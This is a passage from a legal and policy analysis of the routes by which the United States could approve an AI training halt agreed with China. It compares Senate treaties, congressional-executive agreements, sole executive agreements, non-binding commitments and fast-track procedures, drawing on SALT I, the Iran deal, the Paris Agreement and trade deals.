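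The House approved the agreement on August 18 by 330 votes to 7, according to *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* (1972) in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The agreement faced more difficulty in the Senate, where Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, objected to the higher Soviet limits. The administration responded that the United States was ahead in bombers, overseas bases and missiles with several warheads. Jackson replied that technology could not substitute for numbers in a permanent treaty.

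Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. He said the balance should include land-based missiles, submarine missiles and long-range bombers, in statements later collected by Arms Control Wonk (2009). The administration accepted the principle of equal numbers only after Jackson dropped a harsher proposal, according to an account in the Congressional Record (1972). That proposal had threatened to end the Interim Agreement if the Soviet Union pursued a large weapons buildup.

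According to Voteview, the Senate adopted the Jackson amendment 56 to 35 on September 14. The amendment changed the American resolution, not the agreement itself, so Nixon did not have to renegotiate with Moscow. But the House had passed a different version of the resolution and had to vote again. It accepted the Senate's version 308 to 4 on September 25. Nixon signed the resolution on September 30, and both agreements entered into force on October 3.

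The whole process took 130 days from signature, about half the time New START needed just to win its Senate vote. But it was slower than approval of the ABM Treaty, signed at the same ceremony, which the Senate approved by 88 votes to 2 on August 3, after 69 days. Going through both houses makes an agreement easier to pass when a third of the Senate opposes it, but it can take longer when hardly anyone does, because both chambers have to approve it and reconcile their versions.

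The delay did little harm in 1972. The negotiators had agreed that both sides would observe the agreements' prohibitions from the day of signature, unless one side announced that it no longer intended to approve them. Both governments could keep this promise by giving orders to their own armed forces, but an American president could not keep a similar promise about private laboratories without some legal power to stop them.

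The Jackson amendment left the freeze unchanged but set a political test for the next treaty before negotiations had properly begun. Jackson later judged the Carter administration's SALT II treaty to be well short of his standard, as Arms Control Wonk notes. A Congress that approved a temporary halt could also set a test for a permanent agreement, for example by demanding that it allow the United States more computing power than China.

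The five years ended on October 3, 1977, without a new treaty. Shortly before, the United States and the Soviet Union separately stated that they would continue to observe the limits while the talks went on. Congress did not vote to extend the agreement. The binding freeze became a non-binding commitment, which lasted because both governments still wanted it. They signed SALT II in June 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

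An AI halt might be harder to extend past its expiry date than the missile freeze was in 1977, when each government only had to keep limiting its own missile program. If the American law capping private training runs expired with the agreement, companies could resume training the next day, even if the president had told Beijing that the halt would continue. Congress could avoid this by having the domestic cap expire later than the international agreement.

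### Does the arms control statute cover AI?

Congress has written the choice between the two routes into law. Section 2573(b) of title 22, in the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* (2021), covers any action that would "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner". The government may take such action only through the treaty power or with "further affirmative legislation" from Congress. The word "further" suggests that a president cannot rely on an older, general statute.

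The original 1961 version covered any agreement to disarm or to limit American forces or armaments. Congress added the words about military significance in 1994, so the section no longer covers minor limits. It does not define military significance or mention software.

A halt that applied only to civilian training would probably fall outside the section. A commercial laboratory's model is not part of the armed forces, and it is hard to describe an unfinished model in a company's data center as one of the "armaments of the United States". The best argument on the other side is that the Pentagon buys commercial AI, so a cap on civilian training would also limit what the military can use. But the section covers promises to limit armaments, and many agreements affect the military without making such a promise. For example, an environmental agreement that made steel more expensive would affect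 the navy without being a limit on warships.

Limits on military AI are much more likely to count. An autonomous drone is an armament, and the model that controls it is arguably part of the weapon. A militarily significant promise not to deploy such drones would therefore need a treaty or a new law. The case is weaker for a model that translates documents or plans deliveries. A cap on all training runs, like the one in the MIRI drafts, would cover both kinds of model, along with future systems whose uses nobody yet knows. It would be safest to assume that the section applies.

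The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, is non-binding. It does not "obligate" the United States to do anything, so the section does not apply. If the same promise were made in a binding agreement, it could rule out fully autonomous weapons, and lawyers would have to decide whether a rule on how the military uses its weapons also limits the weapons themselves.

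Either a treaty or a new law satisfies section 2573(b), so the section does not stop Congress from approving a halt by ordinary majority. It mainly restricts a president who wants to act without Congress. Even that restriction is open to argument, because the section refers to action taken under an act of Congress, and a president might claim that an agreement based only on his constitutional powers is not such action.

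### The 1996 opinion

In November 1996, Congress was debating whether to require that any substantive change to the ABM Treaty go through the Senate as a treaty. The White House asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Congress could instead authorize the president to make such a change by executive agreement. The office concluded that Congress could, even for an arms control treaty.

Its argument starts from a treaty's two kinds of legal effect. Congress can already override a treaty's effect as domestic law by passing a later statute. The treaty's international obligations are more like a contract, which the parties can change if they all agree. The office reasoned that a president has his greatest authority when he acts with the approval of Congress, and that their combined powers over foreign affairs are enough to approve the American side of such a change.

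The office supported this with examples. Section 2573(b) allows legislation as an alternative to a treaty, and Congress had used that alternative for the SALT I Interim Agreement. Congress had also approved American participation in a Sinai early-warning system in 1975 and a Sinai peacekeeping force in 1981, both by statute. In 1921, after the Senate refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, Congress ended the war with Germany by joint resolution. The office inferred that if Congress can make peace by legislation, it can also authorize arms control agreements that help to keep the peace.

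The opinion would give a president solid support for sending a halt agreement to both houses. It would not bind the courts or the Senate, though, and it came from an office in the executive branch, which benefits from having a choice of routes. The office also saw no distinction between authorization and "pre-authorization", since authority must always come before the president takes the step that has legal effect. That helps the argument for approving a halt early, but the office was dealing with changes to a treaty that senators had already read and approved.

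The Senate's position is stronger in practice than in the opinion. A State Department lawyer wrote in 1988 that neither the Constitution nor the arms control statute requires a president to use a particular route. He added that all but one of the significant arms control agreements of the previous few decades had gone to the Senate as treaties.

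## Could a president commit the United States to a halt alone?

A president could, within days and without a vote in Congress, promise China a halt, but he probably could not make American companies keep it. His own constitutional powers cover dealings with foreign governments and command of the armed forces, but they do not include the general power to regulate private business that he would need to stop a commercial training run. Presidents who act alone usually promise what existing law lets them deliver, and a halt like the one in the MIRI drafts goes well beyond that.

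### Where the authority comes from

A sole executive agreement binds the United States based on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. Article II makes the president commander in chief but does not mention executive agreements. The Supreme Court has still accepted some, mainly those that settled claims against foreign governments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

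Presidents make wide use of their power to enter international agreements without Congress's approval. Since late 2023, the State Department has cited Article II alone as authority for a security agreement with Ukraine, a Ukrainian reconstruction fund and the Trump administration's Board of Peace. Courts have said little about the limits of this power. In 1953 a federal appeals court struck down an agreement meant to keep foreign potatoes out of the American food market, reasoning that the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) cautions that the president had also ignored a procedure set by statute, so the court might have ruled differently without that law.

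Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government can disown its consent for violating domestic law only if the violation was obvious and the rule was fundamental. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. A president might therefore bind the country under international law to a halt that he had no power to enforce at home. Beijing would have little reason to value such a promise.

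### Ordering a private laboratory to stop

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion sorted presidential actions into three categories, which courts still use. A president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will.

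An order to a laboratory to stop training would fall into the first category if Congress had passed a law capping training runs. Without such a law, the president would look for authority in an older statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and the company disabled them for every customer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government did not publish the order, but its most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the legal site Just Security. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the order fits the export rules, partly because it covered whole models rather than particular outputs that a foreign user had received. Those rules would be even harder to apply to training, since a run by American staff in an American data center exports nothing.

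The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Joe Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training, as Lawfare recounts. Government lawyers might argue that the act's authority to allocate scarce materials covers computing power, but Congress wrote it mainly to get things made. Lawfare also reports that the act's latest extension runs only through September 2026, so relying on it after that would require another renewal. The Supreme Court also often refuses to find powers of great economic and political importance in a statute that does not clearly grant them, and the power to stop the main work of several of the country's largest companies would surely be that important.

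If no statute applied, the order would fall into the uncertain middle category at best. Truman lost even though the country was at war and the army needed steel. A halt that also limited American armaments might fall into the weakest category, because section 2573(b) allows such limits only by treaty or statute. But a president might gain some time before a court stopped him. The government held the steel mills for most of the eight weeks between Truman's order and the Supreme Court's ruling.

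*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is more encouraging for presidents. To free the American hostages in Tehran, Jimmy Carter had agreed to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm with an unpaid bill, challenged the arrangement. The Court found no statute that specifically authorized the president to suspend the lawsuits, but it upheld the suspension because presidents had long settled such claims and Congress had accepted the practice. A president who halted AI training could point to no comparable history, and would be ordering companies to stop some of their work rather than just moving their legal claims to a tribunal.

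In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court relied on executive agreements to set aside a state law. California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Clinton administration had negotiated agreements under which a German foundation would compensate victims. By five votes to four, the justices held that California's law interfered with the foreign policy behind those agreements. The decision could help a president if a state law obstructed the halt, for example by requiring laboratories to publish training methods that the halt kept secret, but setting aside that law would not create a federal ban on training.

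*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the most serious obstacle. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom American police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the ruling was not enforceable as domestic law and that the president could not make it so, because only Congress can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law. If treaties approved by the Senate did not let Bush give orders to Texas judges, a sole executive agreement with China would hardly let a president give orders to a company. The president's lawyers could reply that *Medellín* concerned state courts, but the Court's objection to presidential lawmaking applies to companies as well.

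### Scoring a halt against the State Department's factors

Eight factors guide the State Department's choice of route. They are part of its Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 instruction to its officials. The table applies them to a binding halt that follows the MIRI model.

| Factor | How a halt scores | Route it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments or risks for the whole nation | Very high: it stops a major industry and admits inspectors | Senate or both houses |
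| Intended effect on state law | Probable, for example on confidentiality contracts | Senate or both houses |
| Can it work without new legislation? | No | Both houses |
| Past US practice | Treaties for nearly all major arms control | Senate |
| Preference of Congress | No settled view on AI; treaty or statute for arms limits | Senate or both houses |
| Formality desired | High, because each side must rely on a rival | Senate |
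| Duration and need for speed | Urgent if a crisis has begun; a short pause is easier to justify than a lasting halt | President alone, for a short pause |
| General international practice | Governments usually ratify arms control agreements | Senate |

Of the department's eight factors, only the need for speed gives much support to a president acting alone. The department assigns no weights to the factors, so a determined administration could let urgency outweigh the other seven. It would have trouble doing so for a standby agreement, because governments would negotiate one when there was no emergency.

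### A promise without legal force

A president can avoid choosing a legal form for the agreement by making a non-binding commitment. The two governments need only agree on the wording, and some scholars think the power to make such commitments follows from the president's power to conduct diplomacy.

The difficulty would be getting companies to stop voluntarily. In *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974), a federal appeals court considered promises the executive branch had negotiated with foreign steel producers to limit their exports to the United States. The producers understood that, in return, Washington would not restrict imports. The court upheld the arrangement because nobody could enforce it. A dissenting judge thought that the promises restrained trade whether or not a court could enforce them, and that Congress had already set out how the government could restrict imports.

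A president might arrange a halt in the same way, by combining a promise to Beijing with promises from American laboratories. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump covering internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They would give up far more by promising to stop training. Any company that refused could lawfully keep training, and competitors who agreed with one another to stop might face antitrust suits.

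### The Iran deal and the review law

The nuclear deal that Iran reached with the United States and five other powers in July 2015 is the best-known non-binding commitment of recent decades. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration told Congress that the deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. Obama could carry out the American side alone because Congress had written waivers into the sanctions laws.

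Congress had prepared for this in May 2015 by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act with the votes of 98 senators and 400 representatives, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *اتفاق إيران في مرمى «الكونغرس»*. Under the act, the president must send Congress any agreement on Iran's nuclear program within five days and normally cannot relax statutory sanctions for the next 30 (Misztal 2026, *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable*). The wait in 2015 was 60 days because the law allowed extra time for a deal that arrived over the summer. Sanctions relief can go ahead unless both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto.

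Majorities in both houses opposed the Iran deal, but they could not stop it. On September 10, 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two short of the 60 they needed, and later attempts also failed. The House voted 269 to 162 against a resolution approving the deal, which had no effect because the deal did not need approval. If the resolution of disapproval had passed, Obama would have vetoed it, and his opponents would have needed two-thirds of each house to override him. With every senator present, a treaty needs 67 votes, but under the review law the Iran deal could have survived with 34 supporters in the Senate, and it had 42.

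Congress could treat a halt similarly under a report-and-wait rule, which would let the halt take effect after a waiting period unless both houses objected. A halt would then need much less support in Congress, but the delay would matter more than it did with Iran. The review law delays US concessions, and in a halt the concession is to stop training, so a 30-day wait would let the laboratories keep training for another month.

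The deal also did not last. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it. Trump did so in May 2018, without needing a vote.

Trump's memorandum with Iran shows how fast this route can be and how easily a president can get around a review law. He signed it on June 17, 2026, and the White House sent it to Congress the next day, according to Arab News' *White House sends text of interim US-Iran agreement to US Congress* (2026). On June 22 the Treasury issued a license pausing sanctions, which Small Wars Journal considers inconsistent with the 30-day wait. Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026) reported that, even before the text reached Congress, some Republican senators had said the memorandum did not need the review because it was only a basis for further talks. Vice President JD Vance cited a Justice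 Department opinion that the administration has not published, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wanted Congress to review the memorandum.

Sanctions relief came only five days after the signature, and a halt might need to take effect as quickly. But the Treasury already had a licensing system for sanctions, while no agency has one for training runs.

### The Paris Agreement

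Unlike the Iran deal, the Paris Agreement on climate change is legally binding, and Obama joined it in September 2016 without seeking approval from the Senate or from Congress as a whole. The negotiators had written it so that it would not need the Senate's approval. Governments must submit emissions targets and report on their progress, but they are not legally required to meet the targets. In the last hours of the talks, American officials insisted on changing a binding "shall" to "should" in the article on rich countries' cuts.

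Daniel Bodansky set out the legal case for joining a climate agreement without Congress's approval in a 2015 paper for the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an environmental policy group. He thought a president would be on fairly firm legal ground if the agreement was mainly procedural, could be carried out under existing law, and built on the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved. He added that binding emissions limits would be a reason to go to Congress. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, made a similar case that year, relying on the 1992 convention, existing statutes and the president's own powers.

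Steven Groves of the conservative Heritage Foundation argued in 2016 that the Paris Agreement was a treaty under the State Department's own eight factors. He cited the risks to the whole economy and the money Congress would have to provide. He also noted that the Senate had approved the 1992 climate convention on the understanding that later targets and timetables would come back to it for approval. This last point has some force, although the Paris targets are weaker than the binding ones the Senate probably had in mind.

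A halt would fail even the tests that Obama's defenders used. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a binding limit, existing law does not provide for it, and the Senate has never approved an AI treaty that it could build on. Bodansky's reasoning implies that a president should take the agreement to Congress.

Paris also shows how quickly a country's membership can change when presidents can join an agreement alone. Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020. Biden moved to rejoin on the day he took office in January 2021, and American membership resumed 30 days later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later. If membership in a halt changed this way, a laboratory would have good reason to keep its chips and staff ready to resume work after the next election.

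### Trade deals without Congress

Presidents have recently gone furthest without Congress in trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of the U.S. Trade Representative*, dated March 2026, describes rapid growth over the past decade in trade initiatives that give Congress no formal role. The Service's 2025 report cites a count of 1,225 trade agreements that Congress did not specifically approve. It calls them "hybrid" agreements because they rest partly on powers Congress has delegated and partly on authority that nobody has clearly identified.

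The deals that Trump announced with Britain and the European Union in 2025 were non-binding. They were among twelve joint statements on framework agreements that the administration issued between April and December of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration went further in January 2026, when it signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with El Salvador, which the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists. Appleton's *Reciprocal in Name Only* reports that Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, told senators the administration would not seek approval for its new deals unless they changed current law.

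Congress has sometimes objected to presidents making agreements alone. Biden's administration signed a binding trade agreement with Taiwan in June 2023 without submitting it for approval. Congress approved it anyway, in a statute declaring that a president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements absent approval from Congress". The law also bars further agreements under the same trade initiative with Taiwan from taking effect without a new vote in Congress. Biden objected to parts of the law when he signed it, but not to that prohibition.

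These agreements are weaker precedents for a halt than their number suggests. A halt would certainly change current law, so it would fall under Greer's exception. The Obama administration likewise said it could join an anti-counterfeiting agreement alone because existing copyright and trademark statutes were enough to carry it out. Some members of Congress reject even that argument, saying that the power to regulate at home does not include the power to promise a foreign government how the United States will regulate.

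The tariff deals also depended heavily on powers that Trump claimed under existing statutes. The Supreme Court ruled against his emergency tariffs in February 2026, and the government stopped collecting them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, this removed the basis on which many of the deals had set their rates. A halt that relied on a bold reading of an old statute could collapse in the same way.

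### What a president must report

A president who makes an agreement alone must still report it to Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally gave the State Department 60 days after an executive agreement entered into force to send Congress the text. Since a 2022 amendment, the department has had to report each month on every agreement the government signed or otherwise concluded the previous month, even if the agreement is not yet in force. The reports go to the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees, and must describe in detail the legal authority for each agreement. Congress would therefore see a standby agreement soon after signature, perhaps years before activation, and would have time to pass a law supporting or blocking it.

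The amended act also covers non-binding commitments for the first time. The department must report such a commitment if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. Coons, who is due to chair the Senate committee from January 2027, could therefore demand the text of a non-binding halt agreement. But the act does not require a vote or a waiting period, and a monthly report might arrive after the halt had begun.

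The State Department must publish most of the texts within 120 days, along with its legal explanations. For non-binding commitments, its explanation has always been that Article II lets the president represent the nation in foreign affairs. The department has often missed the deadline. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, urged it to report more promptly and completely. The publisher of Lawfare has sued over late and missing texts, and on August 31 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

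The act has two gaps that matter for AI. It exempts non-binding commitments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. It also has no explicit rule requiring the government to write down non-binding oral agreements, as it must with binding ones. The November understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI could fall into both gaps, since it concerns the armed forces and no written statement from the talks included it.

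## What does trade promotion authority promise, and how fast is it?

Under trade promotion authority (TPA), Congress promises the president that it will vote on a finished trade agreement by a deadline, by simple majority and without amendments. The deadline covers only the last stage of approval, and either house can cancel it. Under TPA, Congress approved the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement more than thirteen months after it was signed, and an agreement with Colombia almost five years after it was signed.

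### The bargain of 1974

From 1934, Congress let presidents cut tariffs within set limits without a further vote. By the 1970s, trade talks increasingly dealt with other barriers, such as product standards and customs procedures, and removing those often meant changing American law. Congress would not let presidents change the law alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements*. Foreign governments had little reason to make their best offers if Congress could rewrite the deal afterwards.

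The Trade Act of 1974 dealt with both problems. If an agreement meets conditions that Congress has set, the president can submit a bill that approves it and makes the necessary changes to US law. Party leaders in each house must introduce the bill that day, or on the house's next working day. According to the U.S. Code's *Bills implementing trade agreements on nontariff barriers and resolutions approving commercial agreements*, a committee that has not acted after 45 days loses control of the bill, and each house may debate it for no more than 20 hours, so senators cannot filibuster. Neither house may amend the bill, so both pass the same text. This avoids the kind of second House vote that the missile freeze needed in 1972.

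In return, Congress sets the objectives and the president has to consult it. The 2015 version of the law lists 13 overall objectives and 21 principal ones, and an agreement must make progress toward those that apply. Each house has a group of members who serve as official advisers to the American delegation. Any member of Congress can ask for briefings and read negotiating documents, including classified ones. A side agreement has no force in US law unless the president disclosed it to Congress before the bill was introduced. Under a similar rule, a president could keep a halt agreement's inspection annex from the public but not from Congress.

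The most important consultation is the "mock markup", which the statute does not mention. Before the president submits the bill, the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee usually debate and amend a draft as if it were already before them, then send him the versions they want. This lets Congress do most of its amending before the ban on amendments applies. The president can ignore the committees' versions, but the committees can then try to take away the fast vote.

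Congress can also use the conditions to exclude countries. The U.S. Code's *Implementation of trade agreements* denies the fast vote to agreements with countries in the lowest tier of the State Department's annual report on human trafficking, unless the president reports that the country has taken concrete steps to improve. The State Department placed China in that tier in 2017 and kept it there for years. Congress could attach similar conditions to a fast track for an AI halt, and China might fail them.

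### Adding up the clock

The 2015 law sets minimum waiting periods and deadlines. It counts the president's notice periods in calendar days but Congress's deadlines in session days, which exclude days when the relevant chamber is not meeting.

| Step | Time allowed or required |
|---|---|
| Notice to Congress before talks begin | At least 90 calendar days |
| Report on possible changes to laws against unfair imports | At least 180 calendar days before signature |
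| Notice to Congress of the plan to sign, and details to the trade commission | At least 90 calendar days before signature |
| Publication of the text online | At least 60 calendar days before signature |
| President's list of the changes needed in US law | Within 60 calendar days after signature |
| Trade commission's report on the economic effects | Within 105 calendar days after signature |
| Final legal text to Congress | At least 30 calendar days before the bill |
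| President submits the bill | No deadline |
| House committees | Up to 45 session days |
| House floor | Up to 15 session days |
| Senate committees, after the House vote | Up to 15 session days |
| Senate floor | Up to 15 session days |

Some of these periods overlap, such as the online posting of the text and the 90-day notice before signature. The 105-day limit applies to the US International Trade Commission, the federal agency that studies the agreement's likely effects, and the president can submit the bill before its report is ready. The three main remaining waits are 90 days before talks, 90 before signature and 30 before the bill, or 210 calendar days in all. The report on import laws can raise the total to about 300 for a trade agreement, but a halt law would not need that report.

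Congress then has at most 90 session days to act. The House meets roughly 150 days a year, and at that rate 90 session days would take about 219 calendar days. Adding the 210 days of notice brings the total to about 429 days, or about fourteen months, and longer if the talks outlast the notice period.

The 90-day maximum applies to bills that raise revenue, which the Constitution requires the House to pass first. Trade bills usually raise revenue because they change tariffs. A halt bill that only capped training and punished violations probably would not count as a revenue bill, so both houses could work on it at the same time. Under the 1974 rules, each would have 45 session days in committee and 15 on the floor. At the same rate, those 60 session days would last about 146 calendar days. That would bring the total to 356 calendar days, just under a year.

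Even if both houses voted on the day they received the bill, the 210 days of notice would remain. For a halt, those notice periods might do harm beyond the delay. A trade agreement is published 60 days before signature, which gives importers and unions time to study it. If a halt agreement were published that early, laboratories could use the two months to finish training runs that it was about to prohibit.

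### Thirteen months for the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement

The first Trump administration told Congress on May 18, 2017 that it intended to renegotiate NAFTA, and talks began exactly 90 days later. On August 31, 2018, it gave notice that it planned to sign the new agreement, timing the notice so that the three governments could sign before Mexico's president, Enrique Peña Nieto, left office. They signed on November 30, the day before he left.

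Democrats had won the House of Representatives that same month. Their leaders wanted stronger enforcement of labor rights and weaker protection for some drug makers, and they had time to bargain because TPA sets no deadline for submitting the bill. A government shutdown delayed the trade commission's report until April 18, 2019, 139 days after signature. The administration spent most of the rest of the year negotiating with House Democrats and then with Mexico and Canada, and the three countries signed amendments on December 10.

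After that, Congress moved quickly. House leaders introduced the bill on December 13, and the House passed it six days later by 385 votes to 41. The Senate approved it on January 16, 2020, by 89 to 10, and Trump signed it on January 29. The Senate vote came 412 days after the first signature. The first 378 of those days passed before the bill reached Congress, and the stage that TPA speeds up took the remaining 34.

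The House majority reopened the agreement even though the bill could not be amended. Publication and a mock markup ordinarily let other members examine a text before the final vote. But Congress did not receive the revised text before the bill was introduced, and it held no mock markup, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022). The bill still passed easily because the Democratic leaders who could have blocked it had already obtained their changes. If China signed a halt agreement under a similar law, a House majority could likewise demand changes after the signing.

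### How the House stopped the Colombia vote

George W. Bush's administration signed a trade agreement with Colombia on November 22, 2006, two weeks after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Many Democrats objected to the murders of trade unionists in Colombia, and their leaders also wanted more help for American workers who lost their jobs. Bush could not reach a deal with them but submitted the bill to implement the agreement anyway on April 8, 2008, expecting the fast-track deadlines to force a vote.

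Two days later, the House voted 224 to 195 to remove the deadlines for that bill. It did so by adopting a special rule, a resolution that sets the procedure for one measure and needs only a simple majority. The agreement's supporters had no way to appeal. Neither house voted on the bill before that Congress ended in January 2009, so it expired.

The House could do this because the Constitution lets each chamber determine the rules of its own proceedings. Even when a law sets out a procedure, each house can replace its own part of it. The Trade Act recognizes the right of either house to change the rules "at any time". The Senate has the same power, but the power is harder to use there because opponents can filibuster a resolution that changes the procedure. The fast vote is therefore more vulnerable in the House, where the majority's leaders largely control the Rules Committee.

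In April 2011, Barack Obama's administration and Colombia agreed on a plan to protect trade unionists. Obama submitted a new bill on October 3, and both houses approved it on October 12, by 262 to 167 in the House and 66 to 33 in the Senate. Approval came four years and almost eleven months after the agreement was signed, but nine days after the second submission. TPA had expired for new agreements in mid-2007, but Colombia's agreement still qualified because the deadline applied to signing, not the vote.

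House majorities have kept using this power. A 1977 law on emergency powers gives members a quick vote on ending tariffs that a president imposes under it. In September 2025 the House voted 213 to 211 to block such votes on several of Trump's tariffs, according to Roll Call's *House Rules Committee moves to protect Trump's tariffs from congressional disapproval* (2026). This protected a president, unlike the House's use of its rules in the Colombia case, which obstructed one. The measure passed when three Republicans changed their votes, after the Speaker promised to end the block on January 31, 2026 rather than in March.

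TPA also lets Congress withdraw the fast vote. Both houses must pass resolutions, within 60 days of each other, declaring that the president failed to consult Congress. Failure to make progress toward the objectives counts as failure to consult, and Congress alone judges whether that has happened. Since 2015, either house has also been able to withdraw the fast vote for itself with a separate resolution, although in the Senate this may take 60 votes. The resolutions depend largely on the committees that oversee trade, so a president who keeps those committees satisfied is less likely to lose the fast vote.

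Even without any of these steps, the vote might not happen by the deadline. The law requires each house to vote within 15 session days after its committee finishes with the bill, but it does not specify what happens if no member moves to take up the bill or if the chamber rejects that motion. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is unclear how, or even whether, a chamber could then be made to vote.

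### The lapse since 2021

TPA has always been temporary. Under the U.S. Code's *Trade agreements authority*, the 2015 law covered agreements signed before July 1, 2018, or before July 1, 2021 if the president obtained an extension. Trump asked for the extension in 2018 and neither house objected, according to International Trade Compliance Update's *Tariffs. Customs. Trade Remedies* (2018). The authority lapsed in July 2021, after earlier lapses from 1994 to 2002 and from 2007 to 2015. Presidents have therefore had it for only about 11 of the past 32 years.

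Renewing trade promotion authority is difficult because the renewal bill can itself be filibustered. In June 2015 the Senate voted 60 to 37 to end debate on the current version, exactly the 60 votes required, after the House had passed it by 218 to 208. A fast track for AI agreements would face the same obstacle. Its supporters would need 60 Senate votes, or a change to the filibuster, before any agreement could be approved by a simple majority.

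Two House Republicans introduced a bill in July 2021 that would have renewed TPA until 2023, with a possible extension to 2026. White & Case's *House Republicans Introduce Bill to Renew 2015 Trade Promotion Authority Law* (2021) described the bill as highly unlikely to pass. Most Democrats in Congress had opposed the 2015 law, and Joe Biden had promised not to negotiate trade agreements until Congress acted on his domestic program. Neither the House bill nor a 2022 Senate bill, which would have directed the president to pursue certain negotiations under similar powers, became law.

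The authority was still lapsed in November 2026. LeClercq (2026), in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, urges the incoming majority to restore Congress's role in setting trade objectives, even if that restrains a future Democratic president. LeClercq, a law professor who worked for the US trade representative during Trump's first term, complains that the Trump and Biden administrations largely ignored TPA and that Biden let it lapse. But the debate she describes among Democrats is mainly about tariffs, and some of them hope a Democratic president will be able to use Trump's tariff powers for other purposes.

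### Does fast track weaken Congress?

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that has campaigned against fast track for decades, argues that it leaves Congress too little control. The executive chooses the partners, settles the terms and signs the deal before members vote. They can then only accept or reject the whole agreement, and rejecting it would embarrass the country abroad. Some critics add that trade agreements now reach so far into domestic policy that Congress should debate and amend the legislation in the usual way.

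Defenders of trade promotion authority (TPA) reply that Congress gives up the power to amend the final bill in exchange for early influence over the negotiations. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the law's conditions may leave Congress with control comparable in many respects to what it has over ordinary legislation. It also notes that a president can negotiate without TPA. TPA gives him a fast vote, which Congress can deny him if he ignores its objectives.

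Events since 2021 support the defenders. LeClercq argues that Congress gave up its main say in trade negotiations when it let the authority lapse, and presidents have since made many deals without a vote. Even the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement might now change without one. On June 30, 2026, the day before the three countries were due to decide whether to extend it, the chairman of the House trade subcommittee said there was a path on which Congress "wouldn't even have to vote", according to Semafor's *Republicans back Trump's USMCA punt* (2026).

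Congress has eventually approved every agreement submitted under TPA, but that record is less impressive than it sounds because presidents decide when to submit an agreement and can hold back one that would lose. Obama signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, in February 2016 but never sent Congress a bill to approve it. Trump withdrew the American signature in January 2017.

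Public Citizen's objection would be stronger for a halt than for most trade agreements. American negotiators have usually encouraged other countries to adopt US rules and avoided major changes to American law. A halt agreement would create a new system of prohibitions, inspections and penalties in the United States, and members of Congress would vote on it without being able to amend it. If the committees skipped the mock markup, as they did in 2019, most members would have no real part in writing one of the most intrusive economic laws in American history.

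### What remains undecided until the vote

Under TPA's main procedure, an agreement enters into force only if Congress sees it and then enacts a bill approving it, and a majority in either house can vote no. The one exception is that the president has a limited power to reduce tariffs by proclamation without a further vote. Trump used this power for a deal with the European Union in December 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service.

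A similar law for AI would make a halt easier to approve by removing the filibuster and the risk of amendments. But if Congress passed that law in 2027 and a crisis came in 2028, the United States would still have no approved agreement. The president would have to finish the text, observe or waive the notice periods, and win a vote in both houses, and laboratories could keep training models in the meantime.

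## Have US agreements been approved before they were negotiated?

Congress has approved many agreements in advance, though mostly on narrow subjects. Since 1792 it has passed laws that let the executive negotiate postal, tariff and nuclear agreements and bring them into force without a vote on each one. The Senate has been more cautious with treaties. In 1792 it twice promised to consent to treaties that nobody had yet negotiated, but it voted again once it saw the finished texts. The closest match to a standby agreement is a 1945 law under which Congress would have approved an agreement on armed forces once and left the use of those forces to later decisions. The United States never made such an agreement.

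*The Fate of the Exclusive Treaty Power* (Williams 2022) treats advance authorization as a normal part of American practice. The important question for a halt is how much Congress has been willing to authorize in advance.

### Letters in 1792 and tariffs in 1934

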